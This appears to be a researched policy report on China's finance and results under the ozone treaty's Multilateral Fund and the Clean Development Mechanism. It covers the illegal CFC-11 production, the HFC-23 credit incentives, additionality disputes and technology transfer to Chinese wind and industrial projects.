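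China's environment ministry says the country had phased out about 628,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances by the end of 2024, roughly half of all that developing countries had eliminated. It expected another 90,000 tonnes in 2025. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* gives a smaller figure, about 510,000 tonnes, for all developing countries together since 1991. The figures are compatible because the ministry counts plain metric tonnes, while the Fund counts ODP tonnes, in which a tonne of a weakly ozone-depleting HCFC counts for far less.

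### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

In May 2018 scientists from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and European universities reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. CFC-11 was a common ingredient in insulating foam, and its production was supposed to have ended worldwide by 2010. The scientists estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 (±5,000) tonnes a year since 2013, and suspected new production in East Asia. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports that later studies attributed around 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China.

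Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, gives a detailed account of what followed. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, bought chemicals from Chinese suppliers online and found CFC-11 in a ready-mixed ingredient for polyurethane foam. It suggested a motive too. China had tightened its building standards in 2012 and begun to phase out HCFC-141b, the legal substitute, in 2013. The price of the substitute rose, and some foam makers secretly went back to the banned chemical. If that is right, one stage of the phase-out helped to undo an earlier one. (Yang draws a parallel with HFC-23, a waste gas that some factories made on purpose to earn carbon credits for destroying it.)

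China's delegates first dismissed the group's report as "baseless accusations", but by November 2018 they called their own monitoring system "extremely weak". Inspectors had visited 1,172 companies, found products containing CFC-11 at ten of them and uncovered two production sites with 29.9 tonnes of the chemical. A second campaign followed in 2019. The government also bought portable detectors, offered rewards to informants and, in 2024, raised the penalties for violations. Emissions fell sharply, soon enough to avoid a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

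China received no formal penalty. Japan had warned that it might find it difficult to maintain its level of support for the Fund if recipients were still producing CFC-11, and Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* noted that involving the Fund in the review made financial penalties possible. The executive committee instead welcomed China's enforcement plans and suggested that it hire an outside consultant to study the causes. According to UNEP's *Statement by the Chair of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund*, China also promised to report on its progress at two later meetings.

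The episode exposed a weakness in paying for verified results. Verifiers checked official figures and a sample of factories that had taken part in the programme, but the illegal plants were small, underground and absent from both. Outsiders detected them by measuring the air, but such measurements can be ambiguous. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, a chemical used to make CFCs. Companies may lawfully use it as a raw material, so these emissions alone do not prove that anyone resumed making CFCs.

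### An easier problem than most

The parties began by controlling eight substances and added twelve more in London. Few factories made them, so China could end its legal CFC production by closing six plants. Foam manufacturing was always harder to police because thousands of small firms might use a chemical that only a few firms produced.

Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were already on sale or close to it, and Western companies stood to profit from selling them. Donors could also estimate the cost. The London amendment's preamble states that "the magnitude of funds necessary is predictable". No one could have said the same of climate change. Donors pledged about $5.1 billion to the Fund between 1991 and 2025. Developed countries later promised $100 billion a year for climate action, a rate that would provide the same amount in less than three weeks.

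Countries that stayed out also faced a growing trade barrier. Parties had to ban imports of the original CFCs and halons from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. The treaty also provided for a ban on products containing the chemicals, so a refrigerator exporter in a non-party country risked losing its foreign customers. Pfluger doubts that other environmental treaties can copy the protocol unless they combine clear and affordable payments with a comparable threat.

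### Did cheaper substitutes do more than the Fund?

A sceptic could argue that the Fund gets credit for changes the market would have produced anyway. Replacing CFCs cost far less than many people had predicted. Some obstacles disappeared without any aid. The IPCC recounts how the US Department of Defense removed a major one in electronics by changing its purchasing requirements. As big companies switched, factories in China or India could adopt processes that others had already paid to develop.

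China's experience supports part of this argument. Its refrigerator makers sold abroad and had a commercial reason to abandon CFCs whether or not the Fund paid them. Foam makers sold mostly at home and had no foreign customers pressing them to change. Pfluger credits the Fund with motivating smaller businesses like these to switch. The Fund also mattered before any factory converted, because both governments had made money a condition of joining the treaty.

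Prices seem to have mattered more once the grants were spent. The foam makers who returned to CFC-11 did so when the legal substitute became expensive, even though the Fund had already paid to convert their industry. The Fund could pay for a new production line, but the owner still had to buy chemicals for it every month.

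## How much did China earn from the Clean Development Mechanism, and what did the buyers get?

Chinese projects earned roughly $5.5 billion to $7.6 billion from the CDM between 2007 and 2011, more than projects in all other countries combined. The buyers, mostly European companies, got a cheaper way to meet their emission limits. The benefit to the climate is much less certain. About half of the credits issued to China by mid-2012 came from eleven factories that destroyed a waste gas, which cost them a small fraction of what they received for the credits. Many of the wind farms and dams behind the other credits would probably have been built without the CDM.

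### From design document to credit

A CDM project began with a design document, in which the developer described the plant, estimated how far it would cut emissions and argued that the project needed the credit revenue. The host government had to approve the project in writing and confirm that it contributed to sustainable development. An accredited inspection firm hired by the developer then checked the design. If the CDM's Executive Board, a UN body, accepted the result, it registered the project.

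After registration, the developer had to run the plant and measure its performance. The Board issued credits, called certified emission reductions (CERs), only after an inspector had verified the figures. About 2 per cent of the credits went to a fund that helps developing countries adapt to climate change. A project could earn credits for up to ten years, or for up to 21 if the Board renewed its approval along the way.

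The number of credits came from a simple subtraction:

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

Project emissions are those of the plant itself. Leakage is any increase the project causes elsewhere, such as exhaust from lorries bringing straw to a power station. Suppose a wind farm sells 100,000 megawatt-hours a year to a grid whose power stations emit an average of 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Its baseline is 90,000 tonnes a year. If its own emissions and leakage are zero, it earns 90,000 credits a year, worth $900,000 at $10 each. Most Indian wind projects used a grid average of this kind, according to *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026).

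This formula assumes that the wind farm would not have existed without the CDM, so developers also had to show that this was true, a requirement called additionality. The two most common methods were investment analysis, in which the developer showed that the project would earn too little without credits, and barrier analysis, in which the developer identified another obstacle, such as a lack of capital. Additionality matters because each credit lets its buyer emit an extra tonne at home. If the project would have gone ahead anyway, the trade adds a tonne to global emissions.

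### More than half of the market

China registered only three projects in 2005, according to the Wilson Center's *Carbon Trading in China*. A year later it had 33 of the world's 428 registered projects, while India had 125, according to *Distribution characteristics and prospects for CDM projects in China*, by Hong, Guo and colleagues. By September 2012 China had 2,310, just over half of the total. *Clean development mechanism in China*, a 2013 paper on where these projects were built, attributes the increase to China's fast economic growth, political stability and reliable infrastructure, among other things.

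China's share of the credits was larger still, because many of its projects were big. Chinese government figures reported by China Daily (2012) show that 880 Chinese projects had received 590 million credits by August 2012. The Board had issued 995 million worldwide by the end of that month, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2025), so China had received about 59 per cent.

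The nearest available figure for the scheme's whole life is for expected credits. At the end of 2022, China accounted for 58.9 per cent of the credits that registered projects were expected to earn each year, and India for 11.7 per cent, according to UNFCCC's *Distribution of expected CERs from registered projects by Host Party*. But expected credits are a poor guide to credits received. By July 2025 the Board had issued about 2.46 billion credits, but fewer than half of all registered projects and programmes had received any.

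The best estimates of revenue come from UNFCCC's *Benefits of the Clean Development Mechanism 2012* (2012). Chinese projects earned $5.47 billion between 2007 and 2011 if their credits are valued at "primary" prices, which were paid to the many developers who sold credits in advance, often before registration. These prices were lower because the buyer took the risk that the credits would never arrive. At the "secondary" prices that traders paid for credits already issued, the total was $7.57 billion. The lower figure is probably closer to what Chinese owners received, since Beijing wanted to see a purchase agreement before it approved a project. India came second, with $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion.

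China's annual revenue from the Clean Development Mechanism rose from $95 million in 2007 to $2.2 billion in 2011, at primary prices. By comparison, the three ozone programmes described above will have brought China about $1.1 billion in total between 1997 and 2030.

Even so, credits paid for only a small part of what China built. Chinese projects registered or close to registration by June 2012 represented about $128 billion of capital investment. Only 6 per cent of China's renewable energy projects had any foreign investors, and about half of those involved money from Hong Kong. Chinese companies and banks mostly financed the plants, and foreign buyers paid for the credits afterwards.

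### What the buyers saved, and how the price collapsed

Companies in the European Union's emissions trading system were the largest buyers. They had to hand in one allowance for every tonne they emitted, but could use a limited number of CDM credits instead. Credits were €1.34 to €3.19 cheaper than allowances on the relevant dates. The companies used 456 million credits to cover their emissions from 2008 to 2011 and saved about €1.2 billion.

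The UNFCCC secretariat estimated that buyers, including Japanese companies and governments, saved at least $3.6 billion from 2008 to 2012. The savings could be much higher, because a large supply of credits also lowered the price of European allowances. No one had measured that effect, but the secretariat calculated that a €1 fall in the price would have saved companies another €5 billion.

The price of a credit fell from $12 in July 2011 to $5 in June 2012, and to less than €1 by the end of that year. Recession had cut European emissions and therefore the demand for credits. The EU also capped the number that companies could use, while the supply kept growing. From 2013, it would accept credits from newly registered projects only in the least developed countries, which excluded China.

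Developers hurried to claim credits before the rules changed. The Board issued 383 million in the year to August 2013 but only 105 million in the following year. The secretariat's revenue estimates stop at 2011, so they exclude this rush. Some Chinese owners may still have earned good money from these credits, if an old contract guaranteed them a good price and the buyer honoured it.

The CDM is now closing. Negotiators agreed in November 2025 that developers could request credits until 30 June 2026 and that the Board should end its main operations on 31 December 2026, according to IETA (2025), a trade association for carbon markets.

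### How Beijing managed the money

China's late start was partly deliberate. Beijing approved its first project only in January 2005, when Brazil and India were already well ahead. *China Successfully Uses Market Mechanism For Sustainable Development* (Kinkead, 2012) reports that officials had spent the time bringing in senior ministries and writing rules that no other host country had. China's powerful planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, took charge of approvals, which many other countries left to a weak environment ministry.

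The commission also turned down foreign donors' offers to train officials and look for suitable projects when they did not fit its plans. The Dutch government signed an agreement in 2001 to work on steel and chemicals, but the two sides reportedly disagreed about how to run the project and who should carry it out, and they abandoned it.

Foreigners could own no more than 49 per cent of a company that ran a CDM project. This rule kept the projects and the right to sell their credits under Chinese control.

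Beijing also set a minimum price, at first unwritten, and the commission refused to approve projects whose developers had agreed to sell for less. From 2008 the minimum was €8 a credit, and higher for some types of project, such as wind farms. Officials wanted a fair return for Chinese owners and feared that cheap Chinese credits would lower the world price. Each approval letter also limited how many credits a project could sell, so a buyer could not obtain more without new approval from Beijing.

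Such a minimum price suits a country that supplies more than half of the market, since buyers have few other suppliers. But the commission could only block cheap sales, not make anyone pay more, so the minimum did not help much when demand disappeared. Beijing lowered it to €7 in early 2012, but by June the market price was only about €4.

The state also took 2 per cent of the revenue from credits sold by renewable energy and energy efficiency projects, 30 per cent from projects that destroyed nitrous oxide from adipic acid plants, which supply the nylon industry, and 65 per cent from projects that destroyed hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). The rates were highest for the projects that produced the most credits for the least money.

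The levy went to the China CDM Fund, a state fund linked to the finance ministry. By 2012 it held more than $1 billion and was making grants and loans for energy efficiency and environmental protection. It also funded public education and climate policy research. The levy thus turned part of China's short-lived CDM income into a lasting source of domestic finance. Kinkead adds that the CDM gave China useful experience for its own carbon market, whose first pilot schemes borrowed CDM methods for measuring emission cuts.

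### Eleven factories and a waste gas

The 65 per cent levy relates to HFC-23, a gas that factories produce as a by-product of HCFC-22, a refrigerant covered by the ozone treaty. HFC-23 does not damage the ozone layer, but it is a very powerful greenhouse gas. Before the CDM, Chinese factories released it into the air.

Hong and colleagues' figures for July 2009 show how much a few plants mattered:

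| Type of project in China | Registered projects | Share of projects | Share of expected credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and renewable energy | 442 | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| Energy saving and efficiency | 65 | 10.7% | 9.6% |
| Methane recovery | 39 | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| Nitrous oxide destruction | 25 | 4.1% | 12.8% |
| HFC-23 destruction | 11 | 1.8% | 34.7% |

By the end of May 2012 the eleven plants had burned about 30,600 tonnes of HFC-23. CDM rules counted one tonne of the gas as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so this came to about 358 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. By then the plants had received only about 299 million credits for it, mainly because credits arrived months after the gas was burned and the rules did not credit all of it.

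In one respect this was a good deal for the climate. Scientists now give HFC-23 a warming factor of 14,700 over a century, according to IGSD's *HFC-23 and China Policy Brief* (2024). With that factor, the same 30,600 tonnes would count as about 450 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The problem was that buyers paid far more for HFC-23 credits than it cost to destroy the gas. In a 2007 *Nature* article, "Is the global carbon market working?", Michael Wara, a lawyer at Stanford University, estimated that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for the credits up to 2012, while capturing and destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) made a similar calculation in 2011. Meng quotes its figures in *Struggle over “super” greenhouse gas*. China's 256 million HFC-23 credits were worth more than €1.6 billion even at that week's record low price of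 €6.30, while destroying the gas cost €43.5 million. That works out at about 17 cents a credit.

Buyers in a market normally pay every seller the same price, whatever the seller's costs, so some profit of this kind was inevitable. The Multilateral Fund would have paid only the incremental cost. But the credits for destroying HFC-23 also gave factories a reason to produce more of it.

Chinese plants generated about 28.5 kilograms of HFC-23 for every tonne of HCFC-22. Destroying that much HFC-23 earned about 333 credits, or €3,330 at €10 each, and cost about €57. Even after the 65 per cent levy, the factory kept more than €1,100. Wara found that producers could earn almost twice as much from credits as from selling the refrigerant itself. A factory could therefore profit from making HCFC-22 that nobody particularly wanted, or from letting its process run inefficiently so that it produced more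 waste gas. (A government that earned rewards for cutting AI compute below a forecast would have a similar reason to inflate the forecast.)

The CDM's rules limited this incentive but did not remove it. A plant could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest level in the early 2000s, and on waste gas up to 3 per cent of that output. Below those limits, a plant still earned credits for every extra kilogram of waste gas. Lambert Schneider, a researcher who later joined the Executive Board, studied the plants' monitoring reports in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011). He found that some plants generated less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for it.

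The Chinese data are harder to interpret. Before the projects began, ten of the eleven plants estimated their waste rates at between 2.4 and 5.4 per cent. Once the CDM required careful monitoring, the same ten reported 2.3 to 3.6 per cent, so the figures do not suggest that the plants became more wasteful. The eleventh, a joint venture with newer French technology, had a rate of 1.1 to 2.3 per cent. The other owners could presumably have reduced their waste too, but they would have lost credits.

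### Was it a threat to release the gas?

In August 2010 the Executive Board asked for ten years of data from five Chinese plants to check whether they had manipulated the system. BusinessGreen's *Don't reform the CDM, says China* reported that project developers denied anyone had deliberately overproduced the gas, and that a Chinese government fund asked the UN not to change the rules. On 26 November the Board decided to revise them anyway, because the existing method could lead it to issue too many credits. The European Commission had just proposed to ban HFC-23 credits from its carbon market.

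Chen Huan, deputy director of the China CDM Fund, complained that rich countries were demanding emission cuts without offering aid, and warned that factories might start releasing HFC-23 again if the CDM stopped paying them. Campaigners at the Cancún climate conference called this a demand for "climate ransom" (Carbon Market Watch, *China threatens massive venting of super greenhouse gases*, 2010). They calculated that the levy on HFC-23 would have brought China's fund more than $1.7 billion by 2012, enough to destroy all the world's HFC-23 for 28 years at about $60 million a year.

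That November, China and India refused even to discuss a North American proposal to use the Multilateral Fund to destroy HFC-23 from factories outside the CDM. The campaigners concluded that the two governments cared more about their income from credits. Accepting the Fund's money might also have made it hard to justify paying CDM factories many times more for the same work.

Xie Fei, a director at the China CDM Fund, answered that the European ban would hurt both sides and violate "common but differentiated responsibilities". EU officials wanted developing countries to make these cuts themselves, which Xie saw as an attempt to give them duties comparable to those of rich countries. He also said that nobody accusing Chinese factories of producing gas to earn credits had properly investigated in China, according to China Daily's *China refutes proposal on carbon credits* (2010).

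A year later, Xie told a Bloomberg reporter in Singapore that without credits the factories would "stop incinerating the gases" because they could not bear the cost. After campaigners accused China of blackmail a second time, he told Meng that he had been describing the companies' views and that his remark "was not a threat".

Xie's explanation is plausible for the companies, since a factory with no legal duty to burn the gas and no payment for doing so would save money by releasing it. But Xie worked for a government that could have passed a law requiring factories to burn it, and for a fund that had taken 65 per cent of the proceeds. Whether or not anyone meant it as a threat, Beijing in practice treated the destruction of HFC-23 as something foreigners had to keep paying for.

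The EU ban took effect in May 2013. The Board's new rules, adopted in November 2011, cut the creditable waste rate from 3 per cent to 1 per cent and would have reduced the eleven Chinese projects' eligible credits from 65.9 million to 23.4 million a year. But they applied only when a project renewed its approval, and EIA complained in *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue* that existing projects could keep earning credits under the old method until then.

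China eventually paid for HFC-23 destruction itself. From 2014 it gave factories 4 yuan (about 65 US cents) for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent they destroyed, still well above the campaigners' estimate of the cost. The rate fell to 1 yuan in 2019. From 2015 new HCFC-22 plants had to include equipment to treat the gas. On 15 September 2021 the environment ministry banned direct releases of HFC-23 and required factories to stop production if their destruction and storage equipment was out of order. An amendment to the ozone treaty took effect for China the same day, requiring countries to destroy the gas as far as practicable.

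Atmospheric measurements suggest that a lot of HFC-23 still escaped. Kieran Stanley and colleagues reported in 2020 that global emissions had reached a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, when official reports implied that they should have been falling steeply. According to IGSD, the ozone treaty's scientific panel estimated in September 2024 that unreported emissions from China made up 18 to 55 per cent of the global gap between measured and reported emissions from 2015 to 2022. Most of those years came before the 2021 ban, so the estimate is better evidence about the subsidies than about the ban.

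### Would China have built the wind farms and dams anyway?

Few people doubt that the eleven factories burned HFC-23 because of the CDM, since nothing else paid them to do it. It is harder to tell whether power projects were built because of the CDM, since they also sell electricity and the Chinese government had its own reasons for wanting them.

In *A Realistic Policy on International Carbon Offsets* (2008), Wara and David Victor compared the CDM's project list with the power stations China was adding. They found that developers of nearly all new hydro, wind and gas-fired plants were applying for credits, claiming in each application that the plant could not go ahead without the CDM. If all those claims were true, China would have built almost no such plants on its own, although its energy plans called for more of all three. Some of the claims must therefore have been false, but the comparison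 cannot identify which ones.

Wind power caused the biggest dispute. In late 2009 the Executive Board rejected ten Chinese wind farms amid suspicions that Beijing had lowered the price it paid for wind power so that projects would look unprofitable and qualify for credits. In *Addressing carbon offsetters' paradox* (2013), Gang He and Richard Morse traced the dispute to a flaw in the profitability test itself. The government set electricity prices, so it largely decided whether a wind farm made money. An investment analysis that took those prices as given could not establish what China would have done without the CDM.

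Barbara Haya's *Failed Mechanism* (2007), written for the campaign group International Rivers, found that more than a third of registered hydro projects were already finished when the Board approved them. This suggests that some would have been built without credits, though developers may have started work expecting to receive them.

The secretariat's own cost figures also raise doubts about whether some projects needed the CDM. The secretariat calculated how much each project would need to earn per credit to cover its costs, after counting income from electricity. Among projects that could earn credits for up to 21 years, the median was $1 for wind and 20 cents for hydro, so half of the hydro projects needed almost nothing from the CDM. The medians were much higher for projects limited to ten years, at $10 for hydro and $28 for wind. These figures cover all countries, not just China.

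Junjie Zhang and Can Wang tried a less direct test in *Co-benefits and additionality of the clean development mechanism* (2011). Coal plants emit sulphur dioxide as well as carbon dioxide, so projects that really displaced coal should have reduced both. Zhang and Wang found no statistically significant effect of CDM projects on sulphur dioxide emissions in China. Other things also affect sulphur emissions, such as the filters many Chinese power stations were installing at the time, so the result is evidence against additionality but not proof.

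Martin Cames and colleagues made the broadest assessment in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (2016), written for the European Commission. They compared credit revenue with investment costs for the main project types worldwide and checked how the rules set baselines. They judged that 85 per cent of the projects they covered were unlikely to deliver emission cuts that were both real and not overestimated. They were sceptical of wind and hydro because credits added so little to the return. Industrial gas projects were more likely to be additional, since their owners had no other source of income from destroying the gas. Buyers could therefore be more confident in industrial gas credits, which campaigners found most objectionable, than in credits from a typical wind farm.

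A company's emissions can also rise even when its project is genuine. In *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets* (2025), Qiaoyi Chen, Nicholas Ryan and Daniel Yi Xu matched Chinese manufacturers that sold CDM credits with similar companies that had not applied. In the four years after a project began, the sellers' carbon emissions rose by 49 per cent relative to the comparison group. This was partly because growing companies were more likely to apply. The projects also made production more efficient, which encouraged companies to produce more. The CDM's formula covers only the project, so it misses most of this growth.

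Defenders of the CDM reply that critics infer too much from profitability. The UNFCCC secretariat argues that a wind farm may be profitable without credits and still be additional, if a coal plant would have earned more. A profitable project may also fail to find a lender. Both certainly happened in China, but the evidence for them came largely from developers, who stood to gain if their projects were judged additional.

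The Board did become stricter. Among registered projects, the share that had gone through an extra review rose from 9.5 per cent in 2005 to 70.4 per cent in 2009, according to River Resource Hub's *Crunching the Hydro Numbers 2010* (2010). Closer checking can catch a bad calculation, but it is less useful when the developer's figures are correct and the doubt is about what the Chinese government would have done without the CDM.

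UNFCCC's *Clean Development Mechanism Passes New Milestone* credits the scheme with cutting or avoiding 2 billion tonnes of emissions and prompting more than $300 billion of investment. The emissions figure is right only if every credit represents a real reduction, which is disputed. CDC Climat Research, a French institute, defends the CDM more modestly, as a "search tool" that helped people find cheap ways to cut emissions but in most cases failed to spread them across whole economies. HFC-23 fits that description fairly well. The CDM showed that Chinese factories could burn the gas for very little money, but only eleven plants received payments, and China did not ban releases from the rest until 2021.

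## Did the Clean Development Mechanism bring foreign technology to China?

The CDM brought some foreign equipment and know-how to China, mainly in its first few years, but Chinese industry learned more through other channels. About 52 per cent of the Chinese projects that entered the CDM in 2006 claimed to use foreign technology, and by 2009 the figure had fallen to about 10 per cent. In wind power, the most closely studied sector, Chinese projects tended to use turbines that came to the country through licences, factories and trade links that predated the projects.

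### What counts as a transfer

CDM rules never defined technology transfer. Developers were asked to describe in the standard design document how technology and know-how would reach the host country, and most studies count their answers. Seres (2008) did this for 3,296 projects in *Analysis of Technology Transfer in CDM Projects*, written for the UNFCCC secretariat. He found that developers almost always took the term to mean using equipment or knowledge new to the host country.

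UNFCCC's *The Contribution of the Clean Development Mechanism under the Kyoto Protocol* (2010) extended the count to 4,984 projects, about half still awaiting registration. Developers expected technology transfer in 1,516 of the 4,984. About 34 per cent of these 1,516 projects involved only equipment, 14 per cent only knowledge (such as training or advice from foreign experts) and 52 per cent both.

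The secretariat also asked the developers of the 3,296 earlier projects whether it had classified them correctly, and 370 replied. The classification was right for 89 per cent of the projects whose developers had claimed a transfer and 88 per cent of those whose developers had ruled one out. It was less reliable on the kind of transfer, since many developers who had mentioned only equipment or only knowledge had imported both. Of the projects whose documents had left it unclear whether there was a transfer, 58 per cent turned out to involve one.

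Even an accurate count provides little information about the size or terms of a transfer. Seres notes that developers never mentioned whether the foreign supplier had charged the market price or offered a concession. They also did not give the value of the imports, which could be a small fraction of a project's cost or nearly all of it. A Chinese company that bought a German boiler in an ordinary sale therefore counts the same as one whose engineers spent two years learning to design boilers.

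The usual method also misses technology that arrives by less visible routes. Lema and Lema (2013), in *Technology transfer in the clean development mechanism*, examined who owned the turbine maker, where it built the turbines and where the design came from in 182 wind projects worldwide. They could then distinguish imported turbines from those made locally by a foreign subsidiary, a joint venture, a local company with a foreign licence or a local company with its own design. The developer of one Chinese wind farm had written that there was "no technology transfer", but the Chinese-owned company that made the turbines in China had licensed the design from Germany.

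Lema and Lema also distinguish between know-how, which lets a company build or run a machine, and "know-why", which lets it improve the machine. A blueprint provides only know-how. An earlier study of China's CDM prospects by the research institute IISD raised the same distinction, listing the transfer of "real technology, but not only equipment" among the conditions for lasting benefits.

### China beside India and Brazil

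Dechezleprêtre, Glachant and Ménière (2009), in *Technology transfer by CDM projects*, compared the main host countries using an early set of registered projects. China had a much higher rate of transfer than India or Brazil in their data, but not in the two larger studies that the UNFCCC secretariat commissioned or produced:

| Study | Projects in all countries | China | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
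| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | 644 registered | 59% | 12% | 40% |
| Seres | 3,296 registered or proposed by June 2008 | 28% | 16% | 28% |
| UNFCCC | 4,984 registered or proposed by June 2010 | 19% | 13% | 25% |

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues link China's high early rate to its strong technological capabilities and its fast growth, which created openings for investment. They suggest that India's rate may have been low because the country was better at spreading technology it already had.

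India's figure is much less certain than China's, however. The secretariat's 2010 percentages leave out projects where it could not tell whether a transfer was involved, which made up 40 per cent of Indian projects and 9 per cent of Chinese ones. The survey found that 58 per cent of such projects across all countries did involve a transfer. If the same share applied in each country, India's rate would be about 31 per cent and China's about 22 per cent, so China's rate may have been lower than India's by then.

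The fall in the share of Chinese projects claiming a technology transfer is much better established. *Determinants of Technology Transfer through CDM* (Weitzel, Liu and Vaona, 2013) used the secretariat's data on 1,752 Chinese projects, in which the share fell from 52 per cent for projects that started in 2006 to 25 per cent in 2007, 13 per cent in 2008 and about 10 per cent in 2009 and 2010. The secretariat's figure for 2004 and 2005 is over 90 per cent, but there were few projects then. The Chinese government approved only 18 in 2005, according to *Clean development mechanism in China*. *Technology transfer in the CDM*, an update covering projects registered by March 2012, also found a decline in China, India and Brazil, while the rate elsewhere stayed high.

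### Gas burners more than dams

Weitzel and colleagues' data show large differences between types of project:

| Type of project in China | Share of projects | Share claiming a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Hydro | 47% | 0.6% |
| Wind | 23% | 30% |
| Power from factories' waste heat or gas | 13% | 35% |
| Methane from mines | 3% | 52% |
| Landfill gas | 3% | 64% |
| Switching fuel, mostly to gas | 2% | 90% |
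| HFC-23 destruction | 1% | 91% |

Every project that destroyed nitrous oxide also claimed a technology transfer. These gas projects were few but very large, so Chinese projects with a transfer made up 19 per cent of the total in the 2010 study but 47 per cent of expected emission cuts.

Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2013), in *Technology transfer in Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) projects*, found a much higher rate among 500 Chinese projects registered by the end of 2010: 39 per cent of all projects involved a transfer, as did 25 per cent of hydro projects, where Weitzel and colleagues had found almost none. Both teams relied on design documents, but Xie and colleagues recorded a transfer whenever any equipment or knowledge came from abroad, which probably explains much of the gap. A dam with one imported control system would count under their rule even if the developer had said it involved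 no transfer.

State-owned companies ran nearly three-quarters of the 500 projects, and 43 per cent of these involved a transfer. The rate was 44 per cent for private companies but only 20 per cent for collectively owned ones, which have ties to local governments. Xie and colleagues had expected private companies to do worst, because they had more trouble getting bank loans and official support. But the sample included only 45 private projects, and they were larger on average, which generally makes a transfer more likely.

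Foreign involvement made a bigger difference. Thirteen of the 17 projects with a foreign developer or financier (76 per cent) used foreign technology, compared with 31 per cent of those in which foreigners only bought the credits. *The Clean Development Mechanism and the international diffusion of technologies* (Dechezleprêtre, Glachant and Ménière, 2008) likewise found that a transfer was 50 per cent more likely when a subsidiary of a company from a rich country ran the project. Beijing's limit on foreign ownership kept majority-owned subsidiaries from running projects in China, which probably reduced the amount of foreign technology the country received.

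Rich coastal provinces had the highest rates of technology transfer. Xie and colleagues found transfers in 55 per cent of projects in the east and about a third of those in the west. Part of the difference arises because dams are mostly inland. After allowing for the type of project, Weitzel and colleagues found that a transfer was more likely in provinces with more foreign investment and more research at universities and institutes, but that research by companies had no clear effect. They suggest that general scientific knowledge helps people use imported technology, while a company's applied research can replace it.

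### Why later projects imported less

Large gas projects dominated the first few years. Developers then proposed hundreds of dams, which rarely needed foreign technology. This shift lowered the average rate of technology transfer, but Weitzel and colleagues still found a steep decline after controlling for project type.

Chinese suppliers had also learned to make more of the equipment. China had long experience with hydropower and by 2010 was the leading foreign supplier to CDM hydro projects. It ranked fifth among suppliers of all CDM technology, behind Germany, the United States, Japan and Denmark. Chinese cement makers had imported Japanese technology before the CDM began, so later cement projects could use equipment already common in China.

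Some of this learning seems to have spread from one CDM project to the next. In Weitzel and colleagues' model, when a province had 10 per cent more projects of the same type, the next one was about 3 per cent less likely to involve a transfer. They found no significant effect when they counted similar projects across a wider region or the whole country. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, found that the national count mattered more than the provincial one. Their model does not control for the year, though, so the national count may partly reflect general technological progress.

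A more mundane explanation is that developers changed what they wrote. Consultants may have learned that the Executive Board did not require a transfer and that domestic equipment meant less paperwork. The legal site China Law Insight adds that China's rules neither required nor rewarded technology imports, and that many Chinese companies associated foreign equipment with longer commitments and greater risk. The figures don't distinguish companies that had learned to do without imports from those that no longer saw a reason to mention them.

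### How Chinese companies came to make wind turbines

Early Chinese wind farms relied heavily on foreign technology. Seres divided CDM projects worldwide into three groups in order of entry into the scheme. Among Chinese wind farms, 83 per cent of those in the earliest group claimed a technology transfer, compared with 70 per cent in the next group and 34 per cent in the latest, which ran to June 2008.

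The Chinese government had meanwhile given manufacturers a strong reason to build turbines in China. Companies that wanted to bid for its large wind farm concessions had to use about 70 per cent local content, according to Xie and colleagues. A foreign manufacturer could open a local factory, form a joint venture or buy parts from Chinese suppliers. A Chinese company without its own design could license one from Europe and start production much sooner than if it developed one itself.

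By April 2009 China had 94 registered CDM wind projects. The Chinese manufacturers Goldwind and Sinovel had supplied 24 and 14 of them, competing with European companies such as Vestas of Denmark and Gamesa of Spain. But a turbine made in a Chinese factory could still have a foreign design, as the licensed German model did. China therefore became independent of foreign technology more slowly than the falling share of transfer claims suggests.

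Lema and Lema tested whether the CDM had opened these routes by comparing the date each route began, such as the start of a licence or the opening of a foreign factory, with the start of the CDM projects that used it. The routes in China and India tended to be older than the projects and independent of them. Lema and Lema conclude that the two countries' existing industries made a wide variety of arrangements possible. A country with no turbine makers has no company that could take a licence, and most of the smaller host countries in their sample imported finished machines.

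The CDM mainly gave wind farms extra income. In the earlier wind farm example, credits at $10 each would add $9 to the income from every megawatt-hour. The owner would receive this whether the turbines came from Denmark or from a factory in Xinjiang. Credits could therefore lead developers to buy more turbines, but the local-content rule had much more influence over where manufacturers made them.

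Credit income could also help an owner afford foreign equipment. Wang (2010), in *Can CDM bring technology transfer to China?*, found that the share of a project's income from credits was a key factor in the decision to adopt foreign technology. This fits the high rate of transfer among HFC-23 projects, whose only income came from credits.

### Did the scheme speed up learning?

One argument that the CDM brought foreign technology to China is that it increased the number of wind turbines built there. Tang and Popp (2015), in *The Learning Process and Technological Change in Wind Power*, note that the CDM had supported a large share of Chinese wind projects since 2002. If some of those projects would not have been built without CDM credits, the credits led to more orders for Chinese manufacturers and more turbines for engineers to install and repair. Companies that license technology learn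 partly by using it, so the larger market could have sped up their learning even though they already had the licences.

Patents offer some further support. Weitzel and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Haščič and Johnstone, who found that companies with wind patents in rich countries were more likely to register them in countries with more CDM wind projects. The effect was larger for China than for other major hosts, though it weakened as a country received more credits. But companies take out patents abroad to protect a market, so a patent does not prove that local engineers have learned anything. Companies may also have been attracted by China's fast-growing wind industry, whether or not the CDM was funding it.

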